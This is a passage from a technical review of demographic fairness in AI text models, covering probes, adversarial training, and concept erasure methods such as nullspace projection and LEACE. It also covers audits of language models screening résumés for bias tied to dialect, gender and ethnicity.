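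This result is weaker evidence of fairness than it sounds. All the applicants met every mandatory requirement, and most of the models shortlisted all of them, so those models could not show a difference between groups. Chen and Xiao acknowledge that the test is too coarse to detect faint effects. An employer with 200 applicants and five interview slots has to draw much finer distinctions, and a small preference could then decide who gets an interview.

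## Experiments that look for the attribute inside a model's representations

Redaction edits the text before it goes into the model. Other methods leave the text unchanged and edit H, the list of numbers that the model computes from the text and uses to make its decision. These methods don't need a list of proxies, because removing the demographic attribute A from H removes it regardless of which words it came from. However, it is hard to tell whether A has been removed.

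The individual numbers in H rarely have a meaning a person could name, so researchers use a probe to test whether H contains information about A. They freeze the trained model, run it on texts whose writers' A is known, and train a small classifier to predict A from the resulting values of H. As with classifiers that read redacted text, a probe may fail because it is too weak, even when the information is there.

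### Race in a model of sentiment

Elazar and Goldberg probed models trained on tweets for two tasks with no inherent link to demographics. One task was to predict whether a tweet had contained happy or sad emojis, and the other was to predict whether it had mentioned another user. The researchers first deleted the emojis and mentions from the tweets. Each model was an LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time and updates a list of numbers after each word. The list had 300 numbers in these models, and H is the list after the last word.

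The race experiments used 166,000 training tweets from a corpus in which the writer's race was inferred from location and wording. The race label therefore largely reflects whether someone writes in African-American or Standard American English, which makes it unusually easy to predict from text. The experiments on gender and age (18 to 34, or 35 and over) used 160,000 tweets from 436 people whose details annotators had looked up. In the balanced data, each group wrote half of the tweets with each label, so guessing a writer's group would be right 50% of the time.

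| Task | Attribute | Probe, balanced data | Probe, model trained on unbalanced data | Probe after adversarial training, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 73.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 73.8% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 64.0% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 59.7% | 57.3% |

A network trained to predict race directly from the tweets reached 83.9% accuracy. The sentiment model had therefore lost some of the information about race but kept a good deal, even though race did not help predict sentiment in the balanced data. DeepMoji, a published model trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis, kept even more. A probe of its representations identified race with 84.7% accuracy.

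Real training data are seldom balanced. To imitate a collection of CVs in which most managers are men, Elazar and Goldberg kept the two task labels equally common but selected tweets so that one group had written 80% of those with one label and 20% of those with the other. The attribute then helped predict the label, and the models encoded more information about it.

The probe itself still has to learn from balanced data. Otherwise it could predict race from sentiment alone, by assigning happy tweets to the group that wrote most of them, and be right up to 80% of the time. With balanced data, the probe tests conditional independence, H ⊥ A | Y, like the test on biographies with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. The probe can still miss some violations.

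### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training tries to remove the attribute while the model is learning its task. A second classifier, the adversary, learns to predict A from H. At the same time, the encoder (the part of the model that produces H) learns to make the adversary fail while keeping H useful for the task. It minimises

error in predicting Y − λ × adversary's error in predicting A,

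where λ sets how much weight hiding A gets.

In the sentiment model, the adversary's accuracy on race fell to about 50% and stayed there. After 50 passes through the training data it was 49.0%, no better than chance. But when Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data, the new classifier reached 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%.

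The gap probably arises because the adversary is trained against an encoder that changes at every step, whereas the fresh classifier is trained on the output of a finished one. The adversary's score therefore shows only that this adversary could not recover the attribute at that point in training. Overfitting does not explain the gap, because fresh classifiers also recovered the attributes from held-out parts of the adversary's training data, with accuracies of 58.1% to 64.3%.

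Even if no probe could do better than 59.7%, the 2p − 1 limit would still allow a gap of 19.4 percentage points between the two groups' rates of positive predictions.

Stronger adversaries had mixed results. Using five at once lowered the fresh classifier's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the model could not learn the task at all. On the unbalanced tweets, one standard adversary left race predictable with 60.6% accuracy. Enlarging that adversary raised the accuracy to between 63.8% and 69.4%, while using five adversaries lowered it to 58.6%.

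Some of the remaining information about race was in rare words. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the experiment ten times and compared tweets that newly trained classifiers consistently got right with tweets on which the classifiers disagreed. The tweets they consistently got right, such as "Naw im cool", contained significantly rarer words, so the encoder had probably seen those words too few times to learn to hide them. But most of the leakage came from the way the network combined words. When the researchers joined the word vectors of a model that leaked little to the sequence-reading part of one that leaked more, a classifier could predict race with 67.8% accuracy. The opposite combination gave 59.3%.

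### Removing a direction

A word vector is a fixed list of numbers that represents one word. Early debiasing methods looked for a gender direction among these vectors, roughly the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", and subtracted each word's component along it. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that this mostly hides the bias. Words with the same gender stereotype still clustered together, so a word's neighbours still revealed its stereotype.

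One response is to remove more directions. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier to predict A, removes the direction the classifier uses, trains another on what is left, and so on until linear classifiers fail. A linear classifier scores each case by a weighted sum of the numbers in H. If w is its list of weights, one round replaces each representation h with

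h − w (w · h) / (w · w).

Every round deletes at least one dimension, and with it any useful information that lay along that dimension.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a way to remove linear information about the attribute A from the representation H in a single step. They prove that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess at A, under any convex loss, such as squared error or the usual training loss for classifiers, exactly when every group has the same average H. If the groups have the same average H, any linear predictor gives them the same average score. With a convex loss, a group's average loss is at least the loss on its average score, so the predictor can do no better than giving everyone that average score. If the averages differ, a small weight along the difference improves on the constant guess.

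There are many ways to equalise the averages, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) picks the one that changes H least in mean squared distance. For two groups it is

h − d × [d · Σ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [d · Σ⁻¹d].

Here d is the difference between the two group averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix of H. The fraction is a linear estimate of which group the case belongs to, and the method subtracts d multiplied by this estimate.

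Suppose that H has only two numbers, that the second is useful for judging applicants, and that there are two women and two men.

| Applicant | Original H | After one nullspace projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Woman 2 | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Man 1 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Man 2 | (−2, −2) | (−2, −2) | (−1, −2) |
| **Women's average** | **(2, 0)** | **(1, 1)** | **(1, 0)** |
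| **Men's average** | **(0, 0)** | **(0, 0)** | **(1, 0)** |

Originally, the first number minus the second is 2 for both women and 0 for both men, so a linear classifier can identify everyone's gender. Nullspace projection removes that difference, but the averages still differ, so it needs a second round, which removes the only remaining direction and leaves all four applicants at (0, 0). For LEACE, the fraction is ½ for the women and −½ for the men, and d is (2, 0). LEACE therefore moves each woman one unit to the left and each man one unit to the right, without changing the useful second number.

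When Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from BERT's 768-dimensional representations, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. Nullspace projection deleted 360 over 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech more accurately than always guessing the most common one.

### What equal averages leave behind

After LEACE, the second number in the example is 1 or −1 for the women and 2 or −2 for the men. Its average is 0 in both groups, but its absolute value still separates the women from the men perfectly. Taking an absolute value is a nonlinear operation that a small neural network can easily learn.

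Even a linear score can separate the groups if a cut-off turns it into a decision. If an employer interviews everyone whose second number exceeds 1.5, one of the two men gets an interview and neither of the women does. Belrose and colleagues say that equal averages imply statistical parity for every linear classifier, but this holds for average scores, not acceptance rates.

Large experiments show the same weakness to nonlinear probes. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to erase attributes such as high cheekbones from four image models' representations of celebrity faces. On new images, linear probes had an average AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.55, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. The experiments used images, but the mathematics of LEACE is the same for text.

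Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, it is intractable to remove a concept from a model's representations so that no nonlinear probe can recover it, while preserving the other information. In the worst case, the representations could hold the concept in encrypted form. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) still described the general problem as largely open.

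### The cost of nonlinear erasure

The strongest recent methods aim for full independence, H ⊥ A. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) measure dependence by looking for a function of H and a function of A that vary together. If no such pair exists in a sufficiently rich family of smooth functions, H and A are independent. Their method, Obliviator, reduces this measure in many small steps, each designed to preserve task information. After each step, they train several nonlinear probes and report the accuracy of the best one.

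On tweets and on the biographies from *Bias in Bios*, probes could still predict race or gender with accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance after erasure with the best earlier methods, but only close to chance after erasure with Obliviator. Obliviator reduced task accuracy less when it used the task labels, and less with representations from newer language models than with BERT's. With DeepSeek's representations and the profession labels, erasing gender from the biographies only mildly reduced accuracy in predicting profession.

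Akbari and colleagues take this as a sign that the trade-off comes from what a particular model has learnt and is not necessarily inherent in the world. That can be only part of the explanation, because occupation is itself correlated with gender, and even a representation that identified every profession correctly would carry information about gender. Better models can reduce the loss of accuracy, but some of it will remain as long as the groups differ in Y. Skewed data increase the loss. When African-American English made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, erasing race reduced accuracy on sentiment more than it did with balanced data.

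In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train two networks. The first converts H into an erased representation, and the second tries to rebuild H from the erased representation and A. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt H and any dependence between the erased representation and A. If the second network rebuilds H perfectly and the dependence is zero, the erased representation provably keeps everything in H except A.

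The theorem guarantees that nothing else is lost, but it doesn't guarantee that A is removed, because it assumes independence from A, which training may not achieve. It also assumes that everything else in H is already independent of A. CVs violate this assumption if women list netball more often than men, and the method then can't both keep the netball club and hide gender completely. Simai and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and report that small violations did only slight damage in a simulation. In their tests, the method kept more task accuracy than Obliviator at the same level of leakage, without using task labels.

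*MANCE* (2026) points out that some nonlinear methods return a list of numbers that differs in length from the original, so the edited representation cannot be put back into a language model to change its behaviour.

### Erasing across everyone or within each label

The conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds carries over to representations. He and colleagues prove that when the attribute A and the label Y are associated, a representation H that is informative about Y cannot be independent of A both overall and among people with the same Y. They also prove a version for linear erasure, which replaces independence with equal averages of H across groups.

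If 60% of applicants in one group and 40% in another are qualified, and qualified people score 10 points higher on average than unqualified people regardless of group, the group averages differ by 20% of 10, or 2 points. LEACE must remove this difference. One way is to score members of the first group 2 points lower than equally qualified members of the second. It could also separate qualified from unqualified people by different amounts in the two groups. In either case, someone who knows whether an applicant is qualified can learn about the applicant's group from the score.

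He and colleagues measured both sides of this conflict on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. Y was whether the image showed a collapsed lung, and A was whether it showed a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

| | Original H | LEACE | LEACE within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model's AUROC for the diagnosis | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
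| Neural network's AUROC for the diagnosis | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| AUROC for the tube among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Ordinary LEACE made the linear model much worse at recognising collapsed lungs, especially in patients who already had a tube. A variant that equalises the averages separately within each diagnosis avoided most of this loss and, among patients with the same diagnosis, hid the tube about as well as ordinary LEACE did. With this variant, the diagnosis still gives some information about the tube, which is unavoidable if the diagnosis is to be accurate.

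Yet ordinary LEACE would have passed the usual check, because a linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as is mathematically guaranteed. Another method, which subtracts the overall difference between the groups from each image's representation, even made the tube easier for a neural network to detect within each diagnosis than before.

### Erasure without attribute labels

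All these methods need a record of each person's A to fit the eraser. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses people's descriptions of themselves instead. A profile may mention a university, a job title or a native language without stating any demographic attribute in a form a database could use.

Their method, H-SAL, computes a representation h of each text and a representation s of the writer's self-description. It averages hsᵀ over all writers to get a matrix that measures how each number in h varies with each number in s. A standard decomposition of this matrix finds the directions in h that vary most strongly with the self-descriptions, and H-SAL removes the top 50. One erasure can therefore cover several attributes. The method works only if the information about A in the text overlaps with the information in the self-description, and Shao and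 colleagues note that the two need not overlap even when each is associated with A.

They tested it on answers from four Stack Exchange sites, training a classifier to predict whether readers had rated an answer as helpful. No user appeared in both the training and the test data. They measured bias as the difference between groups in true positive rates, combined over helpful and unhelpful answers. For attributes with more than two groups, they used twice the standard deviation of the rates. The figures below are in percentage points, averaged over BERT, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

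| Attribute and site | No erasure | 50 random directions | Erasure with attribute labels | H-SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country, Stack Overflow | 11.5 | 10.8 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Country, Mathematics | 9.7 | 9.3 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Type of display name, Stack Overflow | 4.9 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Reputation, Mathematics | 11.8 | 11.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Level of activity, English | 9.6 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| Gender, SuperUser | 11.6 | 10.7 | 11.6 | 10.4 |

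H-SAL often matched or beat erasure with the actual labels. Shao and colleagues suggest that a label such as "Canada" is a crude summary, while a profile contains many related cues. But H-SAL also reduced accuracy more, by 0.7 to 3.9 points, compared with at most 1.3 for the method with labels. The largest loss was for country on the Mathematics site, where accuracy fell from 61.0% to 57.1%. Since guessing would give 50%, the classifier lost over a third of its advantage over chance. The gap may have narrowed partly because the classifier became weaker, since one that guesses at random treats all groups alike. A profile can also show expertise, so removing whatever an answer shares with it may remove signs of a good answer.

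The evidence on gender is weak. The researchers inferred gender from first names. The SuperUser test contained only 376 answers, so the uncertainty range for the original 11.6-point gap is wide, from about 5 to 22 points. When the method with labels also removed 50 directions, it reduced that gap to 4.8 points, much further than H-SAL did.

### From representations to decisions

Elazar and Goldberg's guarantee for a fully independent H covers demographic parity. In an appendix, they also claim that decisions based on such an H satisfy equalized odds when the labels are balanced. The two-coin pattern is a counterexample to this claim. If a model's representation and decision both equal Y XOR A, it accepts half of each group but classifies everyone in one group correctly and everyone in the other incorrectly.

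Linear erasure guarantees only that a linear classifier cannot recover the attribute. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE, a linear erasure method, to BERT's representations of the *Bias in Bios* biographies, after which a linear probe could predict gender no better than chance. They measured the difference between women's and men's true positive rates in each profession and combined the differences into one figure.

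| | Accuracy on profession | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Original representations | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, with the profession classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Refitting the classifier to the erased representations brought the gap back to 80% of its original size. A linear probe for gender would have given the same reassuring result with or without refitting. The theorem about erasing within labels offers an explanation. LEACE equalises women's and men's average representations across all professions combined, but the gap compares women and men in the same profession, where their representations can still differ.

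Nonlinear erasure has done better at reducing gaps in models' decisions, though in fewer tests. When Akbari and colleagues removed information about race from representations of tweets step by step, the gaps between racial groups in positive predictions and true positive rates both narrowed. They tested only sentiment classification, using BERT and DeepSeek.

Decisions can also be independent of A even when H depends on A. In the example with four applicants, everyone's gender can be determined from the original H, but an employer who interviews the applicants whose second number is above zero will see one woman and one man. The recruitment experiment by Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys also suggested that more leakage need not mean a larger gap.

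Like the guessing experiments on text, a probe cannot show which information a model uses. Linear probes recover part-of-speech information best from BERT's earlier layers, but when Belrose and colleagues erased this information from one layer at a time, BERT's predictions worsened most at layer 11 of 12. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that classifies the sentiment of political news. Its predictions may be correlated with the presence of a politician's name even if the model responds only to the adjectives journalists use about that politician.

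To separate the two, Feder and colleagues train a second copy of the language model to forget one concept, such as gender or race, while retaining others that are correlated with it. They estimate the concept's effect by measuring how much the classifier's predictions change when it uses this copy. They make the copy forget through adversarial training, but this can leave some of the concept behind, as it did with race in the tweets. If it does, the estimate may be too small.

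## Audits of decisions made on text without demographic terms

An audit measures a model's decisions rather than what the model has encoded. The auditor makes several copies of one résumé that differ only in a cue to the attribute A, has the model judge each copy, and compares the results. Social scientists call this a correspondence experiment and have long run it on human employers, mostly by sending out matched applications under different names. Because the qualifications are the same in every copy, a systematic difference in the decisions must come from the cue.

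Swapping names tests how an explicit mention affects decisions, but redaction would remove that mention. An audit of redacted text needs to vary cues that survive redaction, such as a language, a hobby or a way of writing.

Such an audit measures only one of the two factors that produced the gap in the netball example. It would detect the 30-point penalty for listing the club, but not how much more often women list it than men do, because the auditor decides who lists it.

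### Same meaning, different dialect

Dialect is unusually easy to isolate as a cue, because two sentences can mean the same thing and differ only in grammar and spelling. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Valentin Hofmann, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri and colleagues (2024) compared tweets in African American English with tweets in Standard American English, including versions matched for meaning. They gave a language model one text at a time and asked about its writer, without mentioning race in any prompt.

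The models, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, assigned writers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial where the writer's tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of these writers and 62.1% of the others. In a hypothetical murder case, they sentenced 27.7% of the writers of African American English to death rather than life imprisonment, compared with 22.8% of the others.

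When the prompt named Black people outright, the models' associations were much more favourable. Training on human feedback had improved these explicit associations but not the response to dialect. An auditor who tested the models only by stating the applicant's race would have missed their bias against speakers of the dialect.

Those models are now several generations old, and a tweet is an unrealistic basis for a verdict. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Minh Duc Bui, Carolin Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to German and found that models linked dialect writers with negative traits and carried this prejudice into decisions. However, the bias was stronger when the prompt stated that someone spoke a dialect than when the person wrote in one, the reverse of the American pattern. Perhaps developers train models to be careful about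 race but not about German dialects. A test with an explicit label is a poor guide to how a model treats unlabelled text, because it can overstate or understate the bias.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Rao and colleagues (2025) in which models showed a systematic bias against Indian job interview transcripts compared with British ones. The differences were linked to linguistic features, although the text contained no explicit demographic signal.

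### Redacted résumés in Singapore

Tan and colleagues' experiment used résumés for jobs in Singapore. They collected 100 job descriptions from 20 occupations, leaving out any that asked for a particular language or ethnicity. For each job, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one résumé with a minor weakness, such as a missing secondary skill, so that a cue could raise the résumé's score as well as lower it.

The researchers then added a section called "Additional Information", which listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. They wrote five versions of the section for each of eight groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian, each male and female). A Malay version might mention volunteering at a mosque, a man's version might mention building custom PCs, and a woman's version might mention baking pastries. This gave 4,000 variants, plus the 100 original résumés without the section. None of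 the résumés contained a name.

The audit first tested whether models could identify ethnicity and gender from the cues in the résumés. The models' macro-F1 scores were 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender, and human volunteers who saw the full section did about as well. Macro-F1 is the average of the groups' F1 scores, and each F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of résumés assigned to a group that belong to it, and recall is the share of the group's résumés that the model finds. A model that always predicted "Chinese" would have a precision of 25% and a recall of 100% for that group, which gives an F1 of 0.40. Its F1 for the other three groups would be 0, so its macro-F1 would be 0.10.

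To find out which cues mattered, Tan and colleagues removed them in a fixed order and asked Gemini 3 Flash to guess again after each step.

| What remains in the section | Ethnicity (macro-F1) | Gender (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds of marker | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.861 |
| Languages, activities | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.474 |
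| Nothing | 0.130 | 0.472 |

Several weak proxies together reveal gender, while languages alone are enough to reveal ethnicity. These results don't show that deleting the languages would hide ethnicity, though. Languages were always the last marker removed, so this sequence includes no test of the other markers without them. The fall from 0.972 to 0.130 compares a full section with an empty one. A résumé that mentions Bharatanatyam, a classical Indian dance, or volunteering at a mosque would still give a model plenty of evidence of ethnicity.

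Eighteen models then made hiring decisions in two settings. In the first, the model compared a variant with the original résumé for the same job and picked one or called a tie. Each comparison ran twice, once in each order, because models often favour one position. A win counted 1 and a tie 0.5, so a model with no preference between them would give every group a win rate of 50%. In the second setting, the model scored each résumé separately from 1 to 100. A group's top-score rate is the share of jobs for which at least one of its five variants got the highest score. If the added section made no difference, all 41 résumés for a job would tie and every group would have a rate of 100%.

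Each setting also had a version in which the model wrote two or three sentences of explanation before deciding. The figures are averages over the 18 models, in percentage points.

| | Choice between two | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst group, no explanation | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| The same, with explanation | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Average distance from the ideal rate, no explanation | 10 | 70 |
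| The same, with explanation | 11 | 76 |

Résumés with markers of Chinese men ranked highest on average in both settings. Chinese and Caucasian groups generally ranked above Indian and Malay ones. Men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups in the scoring setting, but only in the Chinese and Caucasian groups in the choice between two résumés.

Asking for an explanation made the averages slightly worse. Some models improved and others got worse, and none of the four statistical tests for a consistent direction was significant. These results show that explanations are not a dependable remedy, but they are only weak evidence that explanations amplify bias.

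The 70-point gap from the ideal has little to do with demographics. If one résumé scores 91 and the other 40 score 90, only one of the eight groups has the top score for that job. A model whose scores varied at random would therefore fall far short of 100% even if it treated every group alike.

The relevant figure for independence is the gap between groups, which is small enough to need careful interpretation. With 100 jobs and a top-score rate near 30%, chance alone moves a group's rate by about 4.6 points either way (the square root of 0.3 × 0.7 / 100). A 6-point difference between the best and worst of eight groups could therefore easily be due to chance in any one model. Stronger evidence comes from comparing the models, which ranked the groups in similar orders. Their agreement was between 0.42 and 0.73 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), which would almost never happen by chance.

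### Stereotyped markers and a missing section

Agreement between models shows that they respond to the same markers in the same way, but it is weaker evidence that they respond to ethnicity or gender as such. Each group has only five versions of the section, and the same five appear in every job, so one impressive activity could improve a whole group's results. Tan and colleagues raise this problem, noting that a robotics club may suggest technical interest as well as male gender.

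Two results give reason to doubt that relevance explains everything. The order of the groups was similar in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. When only the stated languages differed, the version associated with Chinese applicants won most often in all four models tested.

The second reason is weaker than it seems. About three quarters of Singapore's population is Chinese, and an employer may value an applicant who can talk to customers in Mandarin even if the advertisement doesn't ask for it. That preference would still make the decision depend on ethnicity, but people could reasonably disagree about whether the dependence is neutral or objectionable, as Tang and colleagues use those words.

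The choice of baseline is also a difficulty because the original résumés lack the whole section. A variant can win because it contains more information about the applicant, or lose because the extra lines are distracting. This affects how far a variant's win rate is from 50% but not the comparison between groups, since every group's variants are compared with the same original. The researchers left the section out rather than write a "neutral" one because nearly any hobby or language has some demographic association. They also found that a résumé's length did not predict its results.

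The experiment deliberately uses stereotypical markers and gives every applicant in a group a full set of them. Real applicants don't all list such markers. Suppose the best and worst groups differ by 6.5 points when everyone lists them, but in reality only a fifth of each group does and the rest write nothing distinctive. The gap would then be about 1.3 points. Tan and colleagues describe the experiment as a controlled test of robustness to proxies, not an estimate of real discrimination, which seems right.

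### Résumés written and scored by language models

Whereas the researchers in Singapore chose the markers themselves, a team at Bocconi University let language models supply them. Elass (2024) preregistered the plan in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. A model would write a CV after being told that the job seeker was a woman, that the job seeker was a man, or nothing about gender. Models would then screen the CVs. The study appeared in *PNAS* in November 2026 as *Automating inequality?*.

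The main experiment produced 35,280 résumés for 98 American occupations, an average of 60 for each combination of model and occupation. The Russian news report *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026) lists the six models as OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek 3.2 and Mistral Large 3. For women, the models more often stressed friendliness, helpfulness and a willingness to take on extra duties that seldom lead to promotion.

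A classifier still identified the intended gender with 81% accuracy after the researchers had removed names, pronouns and other direct references. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) rightly points out that this result concerns machine-written text with an assigned gender and does not measure how well an employer could guess a real applicant's gender. The models that wrote the text introduced most of the gender signal. Leininger and colleagues found the same in German.

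The gap between women's and men's scores varied with the gender make-up of the occupation. Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where they hold less than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%. In a simulated first round of hiring for the most male-dominated occupations, women's chance of getting through was 4.8 percentage points lower than men's.

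Gender could reach these scores along two paths:

assigned gender → wording of the résumé → score

assigned gender → stated gender → score.

The researchers tested the effects of stated gender and wording separately. Changing the stated gender from female to male could change a model's score for the same document, and the wording that models had chosen for women and men also affected the result. Redaction would remove the stated gender but leave the wording. The 4.8-point gap comes from a process in which both could affect the score, so it probably overstates the gap that would remain after redaction.

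Even so, the gap is far below the 2p − 1 limit. If 81% were the best achievable accuracy, that limit would be 62 points for decisions based on the redacted text. The models' decisions reflected only a small part of the demographic information a classifier could detect in that text.

Giving the models detailed information about education and experience made the résumés for women and men more alike, presumably because it left the models less to invent, but it did not remove the bias in scoring. *Integrating Agentic AI with ERP Systems for Project Based Recruitment*, a student thesis from Denmark, reports a compatible result from comparing three levels of difference in writing style. Larger differences increased the bias in screening, even in set-ups that were otherwise fairer.

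### Opposite gaps that average to zero

Across all 98 occupations, the average difference between women's and men's scores was close to zero, so an auditor who reported only that average would have concluded that the models showed no gender bias.

Suppose a model screens 100 women and 100 men for each of two jobs.

| Job | Women who pass | Men who pass |
|---|---|---|
| Electrician | 40% | 50% |
| Nurse | 50% | 40% |
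| Both together | 45% | 45% |

In this pool the decision satisfies demographic parity, f(X) ⊥ A. But among people applying for the same job, it still depends on gender, which is what an applicant for either job would care about. The parity also holds only because of how applicants are split between the two jobs. If 450 women and 450 men apply to be electricians and 50 of each apply to be nurses, the same model passes 41% of the women and 49% of the men.

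Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, one of the outside experts in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), thinks the study's most interesting result is that a system can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation. He therefore argues that audits should examine each occupation separately. He thinks the differences are small and need cautious interpretation, but that even a small difference can accumulate when a system applies it automatically to thousands of applications.

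The pattern does not seem to be limited to the United States. Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) switched the name and gender on more than 14,000 synthetic Mexican CVs and also found gaps in opposite directions in masculine and feminised occupations.

Dividing the results by occupation helps, but opposite differences can still cancel out within an occupation. For example, a model might favour women over men among applicants with long experience and do the reverse among beginners. An average difference of zero therefore does not establish that decisions are independent of demographic attributes. In Fawkes and Evans's two-variable example, Employer Q accepted half of each group, yet every decision depended on the group. Groups with equal average scores can also have unequal acceptance rates, as can happen after linear erasure.

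### Why audits disagree about direction

Most hiring audits of language models vary names or pronouns rather than using redacted text. Their results conflict so much that an employer could find an audit to support almost any view.

Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* describes a 2024 audit that combined about 550 résumés and 550 job descriptions with 80 names. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a much larger audit by An and colleagues (2025), which used about 361,000 résumés. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models pairs of CVs and swapped male and female first names within each pair. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* summarises a fourth audit, which used interview transcripts as well as résumés. *Minimal But Conditional*, a preprint from July 2026, tested three current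 models under conditions meant to provoke bias.

| Audit | Cue | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | Names | Match résumés to job descriptions | White-associated names preferred |
| VoxDev | Names | Score résumés | Women favoured, Black men disadvantaged |
| Knowledge at Wharton | Names and pronouns | Rate applicants | Women and people of colour rated above white men |
| Rozado | First names | Choose one of two CVs | Women favoured |
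| *Minimal But Conditional* | Signals of race and gender | Evaluate résumés | Very small effects |
| Bocconi study in *PNAS* | Stated gender and wording | Score résumés | Opposite gaps by occupation |
| Tan and colleagues | Languages, activities, volunteering, hobbies | Choose one of two; score | Chinese and Caucasian men favoured |

The 2024 audit in the table's first row differs from the newer ones in model, task and measure, so comparing their results can't show which difference matters. Instead of asking a chatbot for an opinion, it tested retrieval models, which turn a résumé and a job description into lists of numbers and measure how similar they are. A name can shift that similarity without anything resembling a judgement of the applicant. Part of the explanation for the different results may still be that earlier models preferred white applicants and developers then corrected or overcorrected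 them.

Carrasco Farré suggests that the cancelling gaps explain why earlier studies contradicted each other. The gaps could explain why one audit finds no gender preference and another, with a different selection of jobs, finds a preference for men or for women, but they don't explain the conflicting results on race.

Comparisons within a single study are more informative, because the researchers change one thing and keep the rest the same. When the Bocconi team stated the applicant's gender, the models recommended on average 1.6% less pay for women, about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. When the team signalled gender by name instead, Antipov reports that five of the six models still recommended less for women in occupations with a large pay gap, but GPT 5.4 did the opposite. So the direction of the difference can depend on the model, and a name can have a different effect from an explicit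 statement of gender.

In Rozado's tests, the models clearly favoured the woman's CV when they had to choose between two, but the difference in scores was negligible when they rated CVs one at a time. A slight preference is enough to decide a forced choice, but it can be lost to rounding on a 100-point scale. Many models also tended to pick whichever candidate came first in the prompt, which an auditor who didn't alternate the order could mistake for a gender preference.

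The preprint *Minimal But Conditional* varied the prompt. It first used a positive control to check that the models could tell stronger candidates from weaker ones, because a model that gives everyone the same mark would pass any test of bias. It then weakened the candidates, loosened the instructions and added the kind of "culture fit" language that real recruiters use. The effects of race and gender stayed very small throughout. The one systematic preference was for applicants who seemed more experienced. Most of that preference came from how the résumés were built rather than from the applicants' apparent age, though a modest effect remained when the prompt was casual. The open-weight model also reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status.

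This result is encouraging for those three models, but it doesn't show how models treat redacted text in general. Hofmann and colleagues found that models that were favourable to a group when it was named could still penalise its dialect. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) found that models also responded when the only cue to race was a college affiliation. Iso and colleagues (2025), whom Tan and colleagues cite, report that newer models show less bias when gender and race are explicit, but still have significant biases linked to educational background.

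Among audits of redacted résumés, those in Singapore and Sydney contrast most sharply. In Sydney, Chen and Xiao found score differences below 0.13 points. The Sydney résumés had no language markers, which were the strongest cue in the Singapore experiment. The two audits also used different measures. An average difference of 0.13 points could mean that 13% of the minority applicants' résumés scored one point lower than their Anglo counterparts and the rest scored the same. If only the top-scoring résumés were shortlisted, as in Singapore, those 13% could all lose their place.

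## Experiments that steer a language model away from the attribute

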